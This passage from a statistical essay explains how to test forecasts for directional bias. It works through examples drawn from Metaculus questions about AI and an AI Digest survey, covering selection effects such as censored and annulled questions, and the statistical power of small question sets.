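logit(true probability) = a + b × logit(p),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A calibrated forecaster has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. If a is above 0, events happen more often than forecast, and an a of 0.5 means that 50% forecasts should have been 62% and 10% forecasts should have been 15%. If b is below 1, the forecasts are too extreme. The intercept measures directional bias, and the standard quick test of whether it is 0, with b held at 1, is exactly Σ(o − p) / √Σp(1 − p). Estimating a is useful because it gives the size of the bias, but it can fail in small sets. If every event happened, the best-fitting a is infinite.

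David Spiegelhalter's test, from 1986, starts from the Brier score, the average of (o − p)². A calibrated forecaster expects a score equal to the average of p(1 − p), and the test asks whether the actual score is too far from it:

z = Σ (o − p)(1 − 2p) / √Σ (1 − 2p)² p(1 − p).

The factor 1 − 2p in Spiegelhalter's z is positive for forecasts below 50%, negative for forecasts above 50% and zero at 50%, so directional bias can cancel out. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to ten events, of which six happen, and 70% to ten others, all of which happen. The forecaster expected ten events and sixteen happened. The intercept test gives a z of 2.9, but Spiegelhalter's z is exactly 0. Spiegelhalter's test is therefore poor at detecting directional bias, though it is good at detecting overconfidence.

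Bröcker (2020), in *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, points out that the plain sum has the opposite weakness, because a forecaster can match the overall number of events while being wrong at every probability. His test sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest, keeps a running total of o − p and uses that total's largest distance from zero, which detects errors that cancel by the end. The test requires forecasters to know every earlier outcome before they issue the next forecast, so it would not suit the Metaculus tournament.

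The Poisson-binomial test uses the exact distribution of the number of events when each event has its own probability. The auditor begins with a 100% chance of zero events and adds the questions one at a time. After a question with forecast p, the chance of k events is

new(k) = old(k) × (1 − p) + old(k − 1) × p.

Once all the questions are included, the p-value is the total probability of counts at least as extreme as the observed one. The test needs no normal approximation. Lee uses it to check whether a survival model predicts the right number of deaths in each period of a clinical trial, where different patients are at risk for different lengths of time.

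### 41 Metaculus questions about AI

Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, ran this test in 2021 on 41 resolved Metaculus questions about whether some development in AI would happen by a certain date. He used the community's forecasts from a quarter of the way through each question's duration, because late forecasts are easy when the answer has become obvious. All the questions ran for less than a year, with a median of 77 days.

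The median forecasts implied 17.48 events, and 11 happened. If those forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent, the probability of 11 or fewer would be 2.48%. Progress was slower than forecast, whereas people usually suspect AI forecasts of underestimating it. Dillon then repeated the test with the 25th percentile of the forecasters' probabilities, which represents a forecaster more sceptical than three quarters of the community. Those probabilities implied 13.65 events, and the probability of 11 or fewer rose to 25.05%.

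The two results are compatible because the record fits the median forecasts poorly but fits the sceptical ones. The median forecasts averaged about 43% and the sceptical ones 33%, while 27% of the events happened. The 2.48% is one-sided, and doubling it for a two-sided test gives almost exactly 5%. Dillon called the evidence weak, partly because a general slowdown in AI could have affected many questions together, which makes 2.48% too low.

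The Brier scores from the same analysis show how Spiegelhalter's test can miss a lopsided record. The community scored 0.2027, and a calibrated forecaster with the same probabilities would expect to score 0.2032. Spiegelhalter's z depends on the difference between these scores, so it would be close to 0 even though events happened over a third less often than forecast.

Dillon also had 16 resolved numeric questions. Eight outcomes were faster than the median forecast and eight were slower, so when each is treated as a 50% question, they add variance but don't change the shortfall of 6.5 events. The expected Brier score implies a variance of about 8.3 for the 41 yes-or-no questions, and the numeric ones add 16 × 0.25 = 4. The combined z is about −1.8, compared with −2.2 for the yes-or-no questions alone. An auditor who had planned a combined test would just miss the conventional threshold.

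### The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025

An auditor often has only the median of a numeric forecast and so can't calculate a PIT value. The median still gives a 50% chance that the result will be higher, so the auditor can include the question in the test as a yes-or-no forecast with p = 0.5. However, this treats a narrow miss the same as a huge one.

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran a survey of this kind, collecting predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI, a research group, later analysed the results with the survey's organisers. Half the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so the group was not especially sceptical about AI progress.

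| Question | Median forecast | Result | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Faster |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | Slower |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | Faster |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Faster |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | Faster |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | Faster |
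| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | Slower |
| OpenAI rates cybersecurity risk medium or higher | 60% | Yes | Faster |
| OpenAI rates chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk high or higher | 30% | Yes | Faster |
| OpenAI rates model autonomy risk medium or higher | 65% | Yes | Faster |

An eleventh question, on AI's powers of persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped that category from its risk framework.

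Eight of the ten results were on the faster side. The expected number is 7 × 0.5 + 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.65 = 5.05. Eight or more can happen in three ways:

- All three risk questions resolve Yes and at least five of the seven numeric results are high. The probability is 0.117 × 0.2266 = 0.0265.
- Two risk questions resolve Yes and at least six numeric results are high, with probability 0.414 × 0.0625 = 0.0259.
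- One risk question resolves Yes and all seven numeric results are high, with probability 0.371 × 0.0078 = 0.0029.

The total is about 0.055, just above the conventional threshold even for a one-sided test. But the question about public concern is arguably not about AI progress. People might worry more about technology because AI is advancing quickly or because of a scandal, or they might hardly notice the advances. If the auditor drops that question, eight of nine results are on the faster side and the p-value falls to 0.019.

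Some choices move the p-value the other way. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to end without an answer because OpenAI had changed how it measured that risk, but Epoch counts it as Yes. The table shows the results under several reasonable choices.

| Questions included | Faster side | Expected | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
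| All ten | 8 of 10 | 5.05 | 0.055 |
| Without public concern | 8 of 9 | 4.55 | 0.019 |
| Without the chemical-to-nuclear question | 7 of 9 | 4.75 | 0.12 |
| Without either | 7 of 8 | 4.25 | 0.050 |
| All ten except two near ties | 6 of 8 | 4.05 | 0.15 |

The results barely beat the median forecasts on two benchmarks, by 0.03 on RE-Bench and by 0.7 percentage points on FrontierMath. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch thought untested newer models might have done better. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model, and too high among those who answered afterward. Neither result is evidence that forecasters expected too little, but each counts as much as the revenue result, which was nearly double the forecast.

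The method of calculating the p-value also matters. With ten questions, an exact one-sided test at the 5% level requires nine results on the faster side, which calibrated forecasts would produce only about 1% of the time. For eight results on the faster side, the mid-p-value, which includes only half the probability of exactly eight, is 0.033, and the normal approximation gives 0.029. An auditor who uses the mid-p-value would therefore find eight significant without dropping any questions. Auditors need to decide which questions to include, how to treat ties and how to calculate the p-value before the results are in.

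The revenue miss is the largest in the set, partly because the survey's starting figure was too low. That figure, $4.7 billion, used an OpenAI number from August 2024, and Epoch estimates that the true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Respondents who expected revenue to triple would still have reached only $19 billion from the higher base, so correcting the starting figure makes the miss smaller but doesn't change its direction or the count of eight. Respondents could also give 80% intervals. Epoch reports that these contained the result 58% of the time for revenue and 87% of the time for RE-Bench, which is consistent with the impression that revenue was a real surprise and RE-Bench was not.

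### Means, medians and modes

Counting a numeric question as a 50% forecast is right only if the published number is a median. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* confirms that the survey's aggregate is the median of the respondents' medians. Many published forecasts are less clear about whether a figure is the median, the mean (the average over all the possibilities) or the mode (the most likely value), and these differ when the possibilities stretch further in one direction than the other.

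Revenue is a good example because it can't fall below zero but could grow enormously. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median of $110 billion for the three companies' annualised revenue in December 2026. Her 20th percentile was $60 billion and her 80th was $300 billion, so the 80th was almost four times as far from the median as the 20th. One illustration is a lognormal distribution with the same median and roughly the same spread, in which the logarithm of revenue is normally distributed.

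| Number reported | Value | Chance that the result is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | $44bn | 83% |
| Median | $110bn | 50% |
| Mean | $174bn | 32% |

All three numbers describe the same forecast, which may be perfectly calibrated. But if a forecaster reports modes on ten such questions, about eight results will be higher than reported, and an auditor who takes the modes for medians will find a bias toward underestimating. If the forecaster reports means, about seven results will be lower, and the same auditor will find a bias toward overestimating. The survey may contain some of this error, since a respondent who entered a "most likely" figure for revenue would have given a number below the median.

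An auditor can also make the opposite error by comparing true medians with the average outcome instead of counting how many results exceeded their medians. In the example, the average outcome is 58% above the median, so a calibrated forecaster would appear to underestimate badly.

According to Bröcker, half the results should be lower than the forecasts if the forecasts are medians. If they are means, the results should average out to the forecasts, however many of them are lower. Bosse and his co-authors also recommend different scoring rules for the two, with absolute error for medians and squared error for means. A mode has no comparable check, because the share of results above it depends on the shape of the distribution.

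Forecasts of when something will happen usually have a long tail of late dates, so the same confusion arises there. A separate problem is that questions about events that happen early resolve first. If a forecaster published one number per question and it is unclear which kind it was, the auditor should ask the forecaster or leave the question out of the test.

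## Can the choice of resolved questions create a bias by itself?

The tests described so far assume that the resolved questions are a fair sample of all the questions the forecaster was asked. This assumption often fails because a question's outcome can affect when or whether it resolves. An auditor can then find a strong bias in the record of a perfectly calibrated forecaster, and adding more questions makes the false finding more statistically significant.

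### Questions about when something will happen

Besides his yes-or-no questions, Dillon examined 41 Metaculus questions that asked when some development in AI would happen. Only seven had resolved. Six of the events came before the median forecast date, and five of those came before the 25th percentile. In a fair sample, calibrated forecasts would produce five or more results that early only about 1% of the time, so forecasters seem to have badly underestimated the pace of progress.

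However, most of the questions had long horizons. An event with a median forecast date of 2035 could have resolved by 2021 only if it happened at least 14 years early. Let F(c) be the forecast probability that the event happens by the audit date, c. If the forecast is calibrated, its PIT value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but the question resolves by c only if that value is F(c) or lower. The resolved questions therefore have PIT values spread evenly between 0 and F(c), with an average of F(c)/2. If F(c) is 20%, the average is 0.1, even though the forecasts are calibrated.

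Dillon knew this, so he went back to all 41 questions and checked how likely each event had been to happen by the time of his audit.

| Forecast chance of happening by the audit | Questions | Events that had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |

Eleven events were given at least a 25% chance, and four of them had happened. If every forecast was at the bottom of its band, the expected number of events is 5.75, and calibrated forecasts would produce four or fewer about 20% of the time. If every forecast was in the middle of its band, the expected number is 7.1, and the probability of four or fewer falls to 3%. So if anything, events happened a little later than forecast, which is consistent with the shortfall in Dillon's yes-or-no questions.

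He put little weight on this result. Comments on one of the unresolved questions in the top band suggested that its event had happened, which would make the count three out of five. The 30 unlikely events are also hard to interpret, because he had only the quartiles of each forecast, and "under 25%" could mean 20% or less than 1%.

### Yes-or-no questions with a deadline

The same thing happens with yes-or-no questions that have a deadline. Metaculus asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. The question could resolve Yes as soon as the Taliban took the palace, which they did in 2021, but it could not resolve No until the deadline.

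Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events of this kind and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. In every audit before the last deadline, these perfect forecasts looked too low. Lehmann also analysed 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, only 35 of which had deadlines after the date of the data, August 2024. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record. The effect should be larger in a small set of questions about distant milestones, where early resolutions can make up much of the record.

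The simplest remedy is to drop every question with a deadline after the audit, even if the answer is already known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends an equivalent rule for testing AI systems on past questions, which is to keep a question only if the auditor could by now have verified every possible answer. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and at least 10% in another broke this rule.

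The auditor also needs to take each forecast from a date that doesn't depend on the outcome. When an event happens early, Metaculus can move the question's closing time back to a moment when the answer was still uncertain. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening within the year, and its chance of happening on any given day, if it hasn't happened already, is constant. A calibrated forecaster starts at 50% and steadily lowers the forecast as the year passes without the event. If the event happens, the last forecast before it averages 31%. If it doesn't, the last forecast is close to 0. Over many such questions, the closing forecasts average about 15%, but half the events happen. An auditor who used the opening forecasts would find no bias.

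### How to count unresolved questions

Dropping questions doesn't work for those with no deadline, and it wastes information, because the fact that an event has not happened yet is also evidence. Medical statisticians have the same problem when a trial ends and some patients are still alive. They know only that each survivor's lifetime is longer than the time observed, and they call such an observation censored.

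To compare one group of patients with a known survival curve, they use the one-sample log-rank test. An auditor can use it on forecasts by treating each question as a patient and its forecast as the curve. The first step is to convert F(t), the forecast probability that the event happens by time t, into a cumulative hazard:

H(t) = −ln(1 − F(t)).

This is the total risk the event has been exposed to by time t, according to the forecast. It is 0.69 when F reaches 50% and 2.30 when F reaches 90%.

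If the forecast is calibrated and the event happens at time T, then F(T) is uniform, so H(T) exceeds any number h with probability e^(−h). The auditor observes the question until the event or the audit, whichever comes first. The average hazard accumulated by then is

∫ e^(−h) dh, from 0 to H(c), = 1 − e^(−H(c)) = F(c).

But F(c) is also the probability that the event has happened by the audit. So for calibrated forecasts, the number of events, O, and the total accumulated hazard, E, have the same average, where

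E = Σ −ln(1 − F(t)),

and t is the event date for a resolved question and the audit date for an unresolved one. A similar calculation shows that O − E has a variance equal to the expected number of events, which E estimates. The test statistic is therefore

z = (O − E) / √E.

A positive z means that events came earlier than forecast, and a negative z means that they came later.

Suppose a forecaster gave date forecasts for eight building projects in the city, and three have opened. The numbers are invented.

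| Project | Forecast chance of opening by today | Opened? | Chance by opening date, or by today if not open | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tram depot | 40% | Yes | 12% | 0.13 |
| Ferry pier | 55% | Yes | 30% | 0.36 |
| Bus lane | 70% | Yes | 45% | 0.60 |
| Tunnel | 20% | No | 20% | 0.22 |
| Footbridge | 35% | No | 35% | 0.43 |
| Car park | 50% | No | 50% | 0.69 |
| Station lift | 60% | No | 60% | 0.92 |
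| Cycle path | 75% | No | 75% | 1.39 |

All three completed projects opened before their median dates, so an auditor who looked only at those would think the forecasts were too pessimistic. When all eight projects are included, O is 3 and E is 4.73, which gives z = −1.73/2.18, or about −0.8. Projects opened at about 63% of the forecast rate (3/4.73), but chance could easily produce a difference this large.

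A simpler method, which Dillon used, is to treat each date forecast as a yes-or-no forecast that the event would happen by today. The expected number of openings is then 4.05, and z is again about −0.8. The log-rank test also uses the event dates, which helps when most of the events have already happened.

The normal approximation is rough for small sets. Danzer, Feld and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reference curve sampling variability in one–sample log–rank tests* that the statistic is skewed to the right when the variance is E, which makes false findings of early events more common, and to the left when the variance is O. Simulation avoids this problem, as it does for the combined test. Here, each run draws a random PIT value for every question and counts the event as having happened if the value is at most F(c).

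A single overdue question can also dominate E. If a forecaster was 99% sure that something would have happened by now and it hasn't, that question adds 4.6 to E, almost as much as all eight projects together. If the forecaster was 100% sure, E is infinite. Fixing the audit date in advance is also important, because an auditor who waits until the count looks lopsided will report a lopsided count even if the forecasts are unbiased.

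Unresolved date questions can also go into the combined test for numeric and yes-or-no questions. The PIT value of an unresolved question lies between F(c) and 1, so its midpoint is (1 + F(c))/2 and its deviation from 0.5 is F(c)/2. By Barnard's formula, the variance for any date question, resolved or not, is (1 − (1 − F(c))³)/12. For the eight projects, the deviations add up to 0.57 and the standard deviation of the sum is 0.75, so z is about 0.8. The sign is positive because a high PIT value here means a late event, so an auditor who codes early events as "faster" has to reverse the sign.

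Haider, Hoehn and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions*, use a similar idea in a check called D-calibration. They calculate the probability each patient's forecast gave to surviving past the actual time of death, sort these values into ten bins and apply a chi-square test. If a patient was last known to be alive at a time the forecast gave them a 25% chance of reaching, their value could fall in any of the three lowest bins, so the method adds 0.2 of a patient to the bin from 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.4 to each of the two below it. A patient lost on the first day adds 0.1 to every bin. Many such cases would flatten the histogram and make any forecaster look calibrated, so D-calibration is a poor choice for a set in which most events are still far off.

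### Records that can only rise

Some quantities can't fall, such as the best score anyone has achieved on a test or the total money a company has raised. An audit before the deadline can show that a forecast of such a quantity was too low, if the quantity has already passed it, but not that the forecast was too high, because the quantity may still rise.

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives medians in January for the best score on each of ten AI tests by the end of December. At year's end, five results are above the medians and five are below. Three of the five high results had passed their medians by September. An auditor in September would find three forecasts that were too low, none that were too high and seven still open. With forty tests and the same proportions, the split would be twelve to zero, and the sign test would give a p-value of about 0.0005.

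The midpoint method doesn't fix this. If the best score in September is at the forecast's 30th percentile, the final PIT value must be between 0.3 and 1, so the midpoint is 0.65. The midpoint is above 0.5 for every open question, wherever its record stands. A forecast of the best score at the end of December doesn't give probabilities for the score in September, whereas a date forecast does give the probability that the event will have happened by then. The auditor has to wait for the deadline, ask forecasters for a distribution at each interim date, or ask them when the record will pass a given score, which is a date question that the log-rank test can handle.

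Prieto's 69 questions mostly avoid both problems, since they asked for a value on or by a fixed date and could not resolve early just because progress was fast.

### Events chosen because they were striking

People often judge forecasters only after something dramatic has happened. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A higher court later acquitted the scientists. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) argues that choosing events this way discredits good forecasters and rewards those who always predict disaster.

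Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 100 possible breakthroughs, and ten happen. A journalist lists the year's ten breakthroughs and looks up their forecasts. All ten happened, but the expected number from those forecasts is one, so the test from the previous section gives a z of 9.5. The list leaves out the other 90 forecasts, which are needed to see that the forecaster was calibrated.

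Numeric forecasts have the same problem. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that forecasters could know and a part that they couldn't. A perfect forecaster predicted the knowable part. An "extremist" predicted the same part plus 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes.

| Average error | Perfect forecaster | Extremist |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.64 | 2.51 |
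| Highest 5% of outcomes | 1.35 | 1.16 |

Outcomes are usually very high because the part that couldn't be predicted was high, so selecting the highest outcomes also selects the forecasts that were furthest too low. In this simulation, the perfect forecasts average a third of the outcome, or 0.7 for outcomes of about 2.1. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster's average PIT value is about 0.92. Ten such questions would give a z of 4.6 in the mean test. The effect is weaker when outcomes are easier to predict. When most of the variation was predictable, the perfect forecaster also did better on the extreme outcomes.

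Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives an example from supermarkets. A forecast of average sales is always above zero, so every item that sold nothing on a given day was over-forecast, even if all the forecasts were perfect. Tichy recommends grouping items by the forecast instead of the outcome. Items with a forecast of five sales should sell five on average, and a gap is evidence of a real fault.

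An auditor should therefore make the list of questions from what forecasters were asked, before looking at the outcomes. To focus on extreme outcomes, Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring the probabilities that forecasters gave to extreme values on every question, including those where nothing unusual happened. On one such score, where lower is better, the perfect forecaster got 0.018 and the extremist got 0.575.

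### Annulled and forgotten questions

Metaculus doesn't score questions that it annuls or marks as ambiguous, so they usually disappear from an audit. This is harmless if the reason has nothing to do with the outcome. But Metaculus warns that some questions have no clear way to resolve No, so the only realistic results are Yes and annulment. If a forecaster gives 50% to twenty of these and half the events happen, the record will contain only ten questions, all resolved Yes.

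About 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). In a set of 25 questions, that would be two. Suppose all 25 had forecasts of 50%, and 17 of the 23 that resolved were Yes. The z is 2.3, which is significant. If the auditor counts the two annulled questions as No, z falls to 1.8, which isn't. It helps to calculate the result with all the missing questions counted as Yes, then with all of them counted as No, and to trust a finding more if it holds both times.

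Some questions stay open long after they should have resolved. After Dillon published his analysis, someone who had written many of the AI questions on Metaculus told him that up to 40 were overdue and would be resolved within weeks. Eighteen months later, they had not been resolved. Dillon had used only 64 resolved questions, so the overdue ones could have changed his conclusions.

Overdue questions may also lean toward No. A news report is enough to resolve a question Yes, but resolving it No can require proof that something obscure didn't happen, such as a government agency adding a few names to a sanctions list.

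### Question writers who favour one outcome

About 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve Yes, as did 29% of the 1,499 questions from the automated system. A low share of Yes resolutions doesn't make calibrated forecasters look biased, since they would give lower probabilities. But forecasters often overestimate how many events will happen. Five combinations of AI models gave the automated questions average probabilities between 37% and 42%. Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No.

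Dillon's earlier analysis of forecasting accuracy across time horizons found that people on Metaculus and another forecasting site, PredictionBook, also overestimated the chance of Yes. These questions covered many subjects, so the tendency isn't specific to AI. In his later set of yes-or-no questions about AI, Yes nearly always meant faster progress, and he reversed only three questions. An excess of Yes forecasts in that set could mean that forecasters overestimated AI progress or that they overestimate the chance of Yes in general.

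Questions written afterwards from news reports have the opposite slant, because journalists mostly report things that happened. In a published test set, Paleka and colleagues found a question asking whether a body would be discovered in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, and a sensible forecast would have been close to zero.

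Question writers can separate a bias about AI from a general tendency to say Yes by phrasing some questions so that Yes means slower progress, such as whether a record will still stand at the end of the year. A forecaster who says Yes too readily will give probabilities that are too high on both kinds of question. One who overestimates AI progress will be too high on the usual kind and too low on the reversed kind.

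## How large must a bias be before a small set of forecasts can show it?

Even when the resolved questions are a fair sample, there may be too few of them to reveal a real bias. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a bias of a given size if one exists. Planners of medical trials usually require a power of 80%, according to *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014). An auditor of forecasts can calculate power too, preferably before looking at any outcomes. For groups as small as the categories in the Metaculus tournament, a test would reliably detect only large biases.

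### The power of the mean test

Suppose every forecast is a normal distribution with the right standard deviation but the wrong median, so that results average d standard deviations above the median. If a forecaster predicts 40,000 daily tram passengers with a standard deviation of 4,000, and the actual number averages 42,000 on days with that forecast, then d is 0.5.

Measured in standard deviations from the forecast's median, the result is d + Z, where Z is a standard normal variable. Its PIT value is the probability that a separate draw from the forecast, W, falls at or below the result. Averaging over all possible results gives

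E(U) = P(W ≤ d + Z) = P(W − Z ≤ d) = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The √2 appears because W and Z are independent and each has a variance of 1, so their difference has a variance of 2. For a d of 0.5, the average PIT value is 0.64.

With n independent questions, the mean test's z therefore averages √(12n) × (Φ(d/√2) − 0.5). The test gives a significant result when z is beyond 1.96. To clear that threshold 80% of the time, z has to average 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, because a normal variable lies no more than 0.84 standard deviations below its average 80% of the time. Solving for n gives

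n = 2.80² / (12 × (Φ(d/√2) − 0.5)²).

| Shift d | Results above the median | Average PIT value | Questions for 80% power: ideal test | Mean test | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 0.76 | 8 | 10 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.64 | 31 | 34 | 54 |
| 0.3 | 62% | 0.58 | 87 | 93 | 141 |
| 0.2 | 58% | 0.56 | 196 | 207 | 312 |

The ideal test for this kind of bias averages the normal scores instead of the PIT values. The mean test has an efficiency of about 0.95, which means that the ideal test needs about 95 questions to match the mean test with 100. The sign test's efficiency is about 0.64. However, the ideal test is ideal only if the forecasts are normal and have the right width, and it fails when a PIT value is 0, as five are in the Metaculus record. The small loss of efficiency from using the mean test is therefore worth accepting.

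In very small sets, the sign test detects bias less often than its efficiency suggests, because counts come in whole numbers. With ten questions, it needs a split of at least nine to one to detect a bias. If d is 1, such a split occurs about 51% of the time, while the mean test detects the same bias over 80% of the time.

### What simulations found

Published simulations agree well with these formulas. Knüppel applied each test to 50 independent forecasts with a shift of half a standard deviation, adjusting the thresholds so that every test had a 5% false-alarm rate. His version of the mean test detected the shift 90% of the time, compared with the 92% predicted by the formula. Berkowitz's test detected it 87% of the time. Knüppel's own tests detected it 81% of the time using the first two powers of the rescaled PIT values, 71% using three and 58% using four. With 100 forecasts, all of these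 tests detected the shift at least 97% of the time, so the choice of test matters most when there are few questions.

Rayner and Rayner (2001), in *Power of the Neyman Smooth Tests for the Uniform Distribution*, used only 25 values and a weaker slope. Their slope gives an average PIT value of about 0.55, equivalent to a shift of 0.19 standard deviations. No test did well:

| Test | Power with 25 values |
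|---|---|
| Mean test | 14% |
| Anderson-Darling | 14% |
| Chi-square, two bins | 11% |
| Neyman, four components | 9% |
| Chi-square, five bins | 8% |
| Chi-square, ten bins | 8% |
| Chi-square, twenty bins | 8% |

Calibrated forecasts would fail these tests about 5% of the time, so most of the tests were barely better than chance. The chi-square test with two bins amounts to the sign test, since it compares the counts above and below 0.5. The ranking reversed on a pattern with several bends, which Neyman's four-component test detected 58% of the time, compared with 8% for the mean test. Rayner and Rayner recommend broad tests for auditors who don't know what kind of fault to expect.

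Blinov and Lemeshko (2015) found that in small samples some uniformity tests do worse than chance against certain faulty distributions, rejecting them less often than they reject the correct one.

Small sets of forecasts reveal large errors more reliably than subtle ones. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Strähl and Ziegel, 2017) reports simulations in which one forecaster's errors were typically more than twice as large as its stated uncertainty implied. A test detected this 88% of the time with 20 forecasts. A second forecaster knew how variable the outcomes usually were but not how variable each one would be. A test comparing it with a forecaster that knew both detected the second forecaster's fault 16% of the time with 50 forecasts and 53% with 200.

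### Yes-or-no questions

For yes-or-no questions, let D be the error in probability, so that events given a probability p actually happen with probability p + D. The same reasoning gives

n = 7.85 × p(1 − p) / D²,

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. If forecasts of 50% should have been 60%, an auditor needs about 196 questions. If they should have been 70%, about 49 are enough. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* calls forecasting an especially "sample-hungry" skill to measure, because each question shows only whether the event happened and not how likely it was.

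In that paper's example, a forecaster says 60% when the true probability is 70%, and the formula gives about 188 questions.

The AI models tested there overestimated the chance of Yes by about 8 to 13 percentage points on average. If all of a model's forecasts had equaled its average forecast, detecting an error of that size would have taken about 120 to 300 questions. The real forecasts were more spread out, which lowers the average p(1 − p) and therefore the number of questions needed, but a set of 40 questions could easily have missed the bias.

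A moderate bias changes forecasts near 0% or 100% much less than forecasts near 50%, so the extreme forecasts are less useful than their small p(1 − p) makes them seem in the formula. For example, if the true odds are always one and a half times the forecaster's odds, a 50% forecast should have been 60%, but a 2% forecast should have been only about 3%.

| Forecast | True probability | Questions for 80% power |
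|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 196 |
| 10% | 14% | 385 |
| 2% | 3% | about 1,600 |

Forecasts near 0% or 100% can reveal only large errors. If events given a 2% chance really happen 3% of the time, fifty such forecasts will produce an average of 1.5 events instead of the expected one, which is too small a difference to detect. If the events really happen 12% of the time, a few dozen forecasts will usually reveal the error. An auditor therefore shouldn't count near-certain forecasts as full questions when judging how small a bias a set can detect.

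### What the tournament's groups could detect

The formula can also be solved for the smallest shift that a set of a given size detects 80% of the time. These are the figures for the groups in the Metaculus record, assuming the questions were independent. Many weren't, so the real figures are larger.

| Group | Questions | Detectable shift | Results on one side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 10 | 1.0 | 84% |
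| Economy | 10 | 1.0 | 84% |
| Research papers | 17 | 0.7 | 77% |
| Benchmarks | 32 | 0.5 | 70% |
| All questions | 69 | 0.35 | 64% |

A bias that puts 62% of results above the median would matter to anyone relying on the forecasts, but a test on any one group, or on the whole record, would detect it less than 80% of the time.

Prieto examined an earlier, smaller set of Metaculus questions about AI, from late 2019 and early 2020. Of these, 23 yes-or-no and 11 numeric questions had resolved, and Prieto reports no evidence of bias in either kind. But a test on 11 numeric questions can reliably detect only a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. A test on 23 yes-or-no questions, if the forecasts were near 50%, could reliably detect only an error of about 29 percentage points or more. Prieto did say there were too few questions to draw conclusions about separate categories.

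### "No significant bias" is not "no bias"

Prieto described the tournament's economic forecasts as slightly too high but consistent with no bias. They could also be consistent with a large bias. If ten independent PIT values average exactly 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 0.32 to 0.68, which corresponds to a shift d of up to two thirds of a standard deviation in either direction. An auditor who reports only "not significant" leaves out this range.

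Calculating power from the observed result adds nothing to the p-value. The mean test on all 69 questions gave a z of −1.8, and if the true bias were equal to the observed one, the test's power would be 44%. Any result that just misses significance gives a power just under 50%. Gelman and Carlin cite earlier statisticians' objections to this practice and add that researchers often use it to excuse nonsignificant results. They recommend basing the assumed effect size on information from outside the data.

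An interval is more informative. The one for the 69 questions, 0.36 to 0.51, corresponds to a shift between about −0.5 and 0.04.

An equivalence test can provide evidence that a bias is small. Its null hypothesis is that the bias is at least as large as a limit, which the auditor sets in advance at the smallest bias that would matter. Suppose the limit is a shift of 0.3 in either direction, which corresponds to average PIT values of 0.42 and 0.58. If the 90% interval for the average PIT lies entirely between those values, the auditor concludes that the bias is smaller than the limit. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the auditor runs a one-sided test at the 5% level against each of the two values.

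The 90% interval for the 69 questions is about 0.37 to 0.50, which extends below 0.42. The record therefore neither establishes a bias nor rules out one of 0.3. An auditor who had chosen a limit of 0.5 in advance, which corresponds to values of 0.36 and 0.64, could only just conclude that the average shift was smaller than 0.5. That conclusion would apply only to the average over all the questions.

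Equivalence tests need even more data than ordinary ones. With a limit of 0.3, an unbiased forecaster needs about 100 independent questions to have an 80% chance of passing. A group of fewer than 32 questions, such as one of ten or 17, can never pass, because the interval is too wide to fit between the limits even if the average PIT value is exactly 0.5.

### Exaggerated estimates

Low power also makes significant results overstate the size of the bias. If the true shift is 0.3 and the auditor has ten questions, the expected average PIT value is 0.58. The mean test gives a significant result only if the observed average is at least 0.68 or at most 0.32, so its power is about 15%. Any significant average is therefore more than twice as far from 0.5 as the expected average.

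Gelman and Carlin call the average overestimate among significant results the exaggeration ratio. They found that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%. When power is below about 10%, a significant result also has a substantial chance of pointing in the wrong direction. For a true shift of 0.3, the tournament's group sizes give these figures.

| Questions | Power | Average exaggeration of significant estimates |
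|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 2.7 times |
| 17 | 22% | 2.1 times |
| 32 | 38% | 1.6 times |
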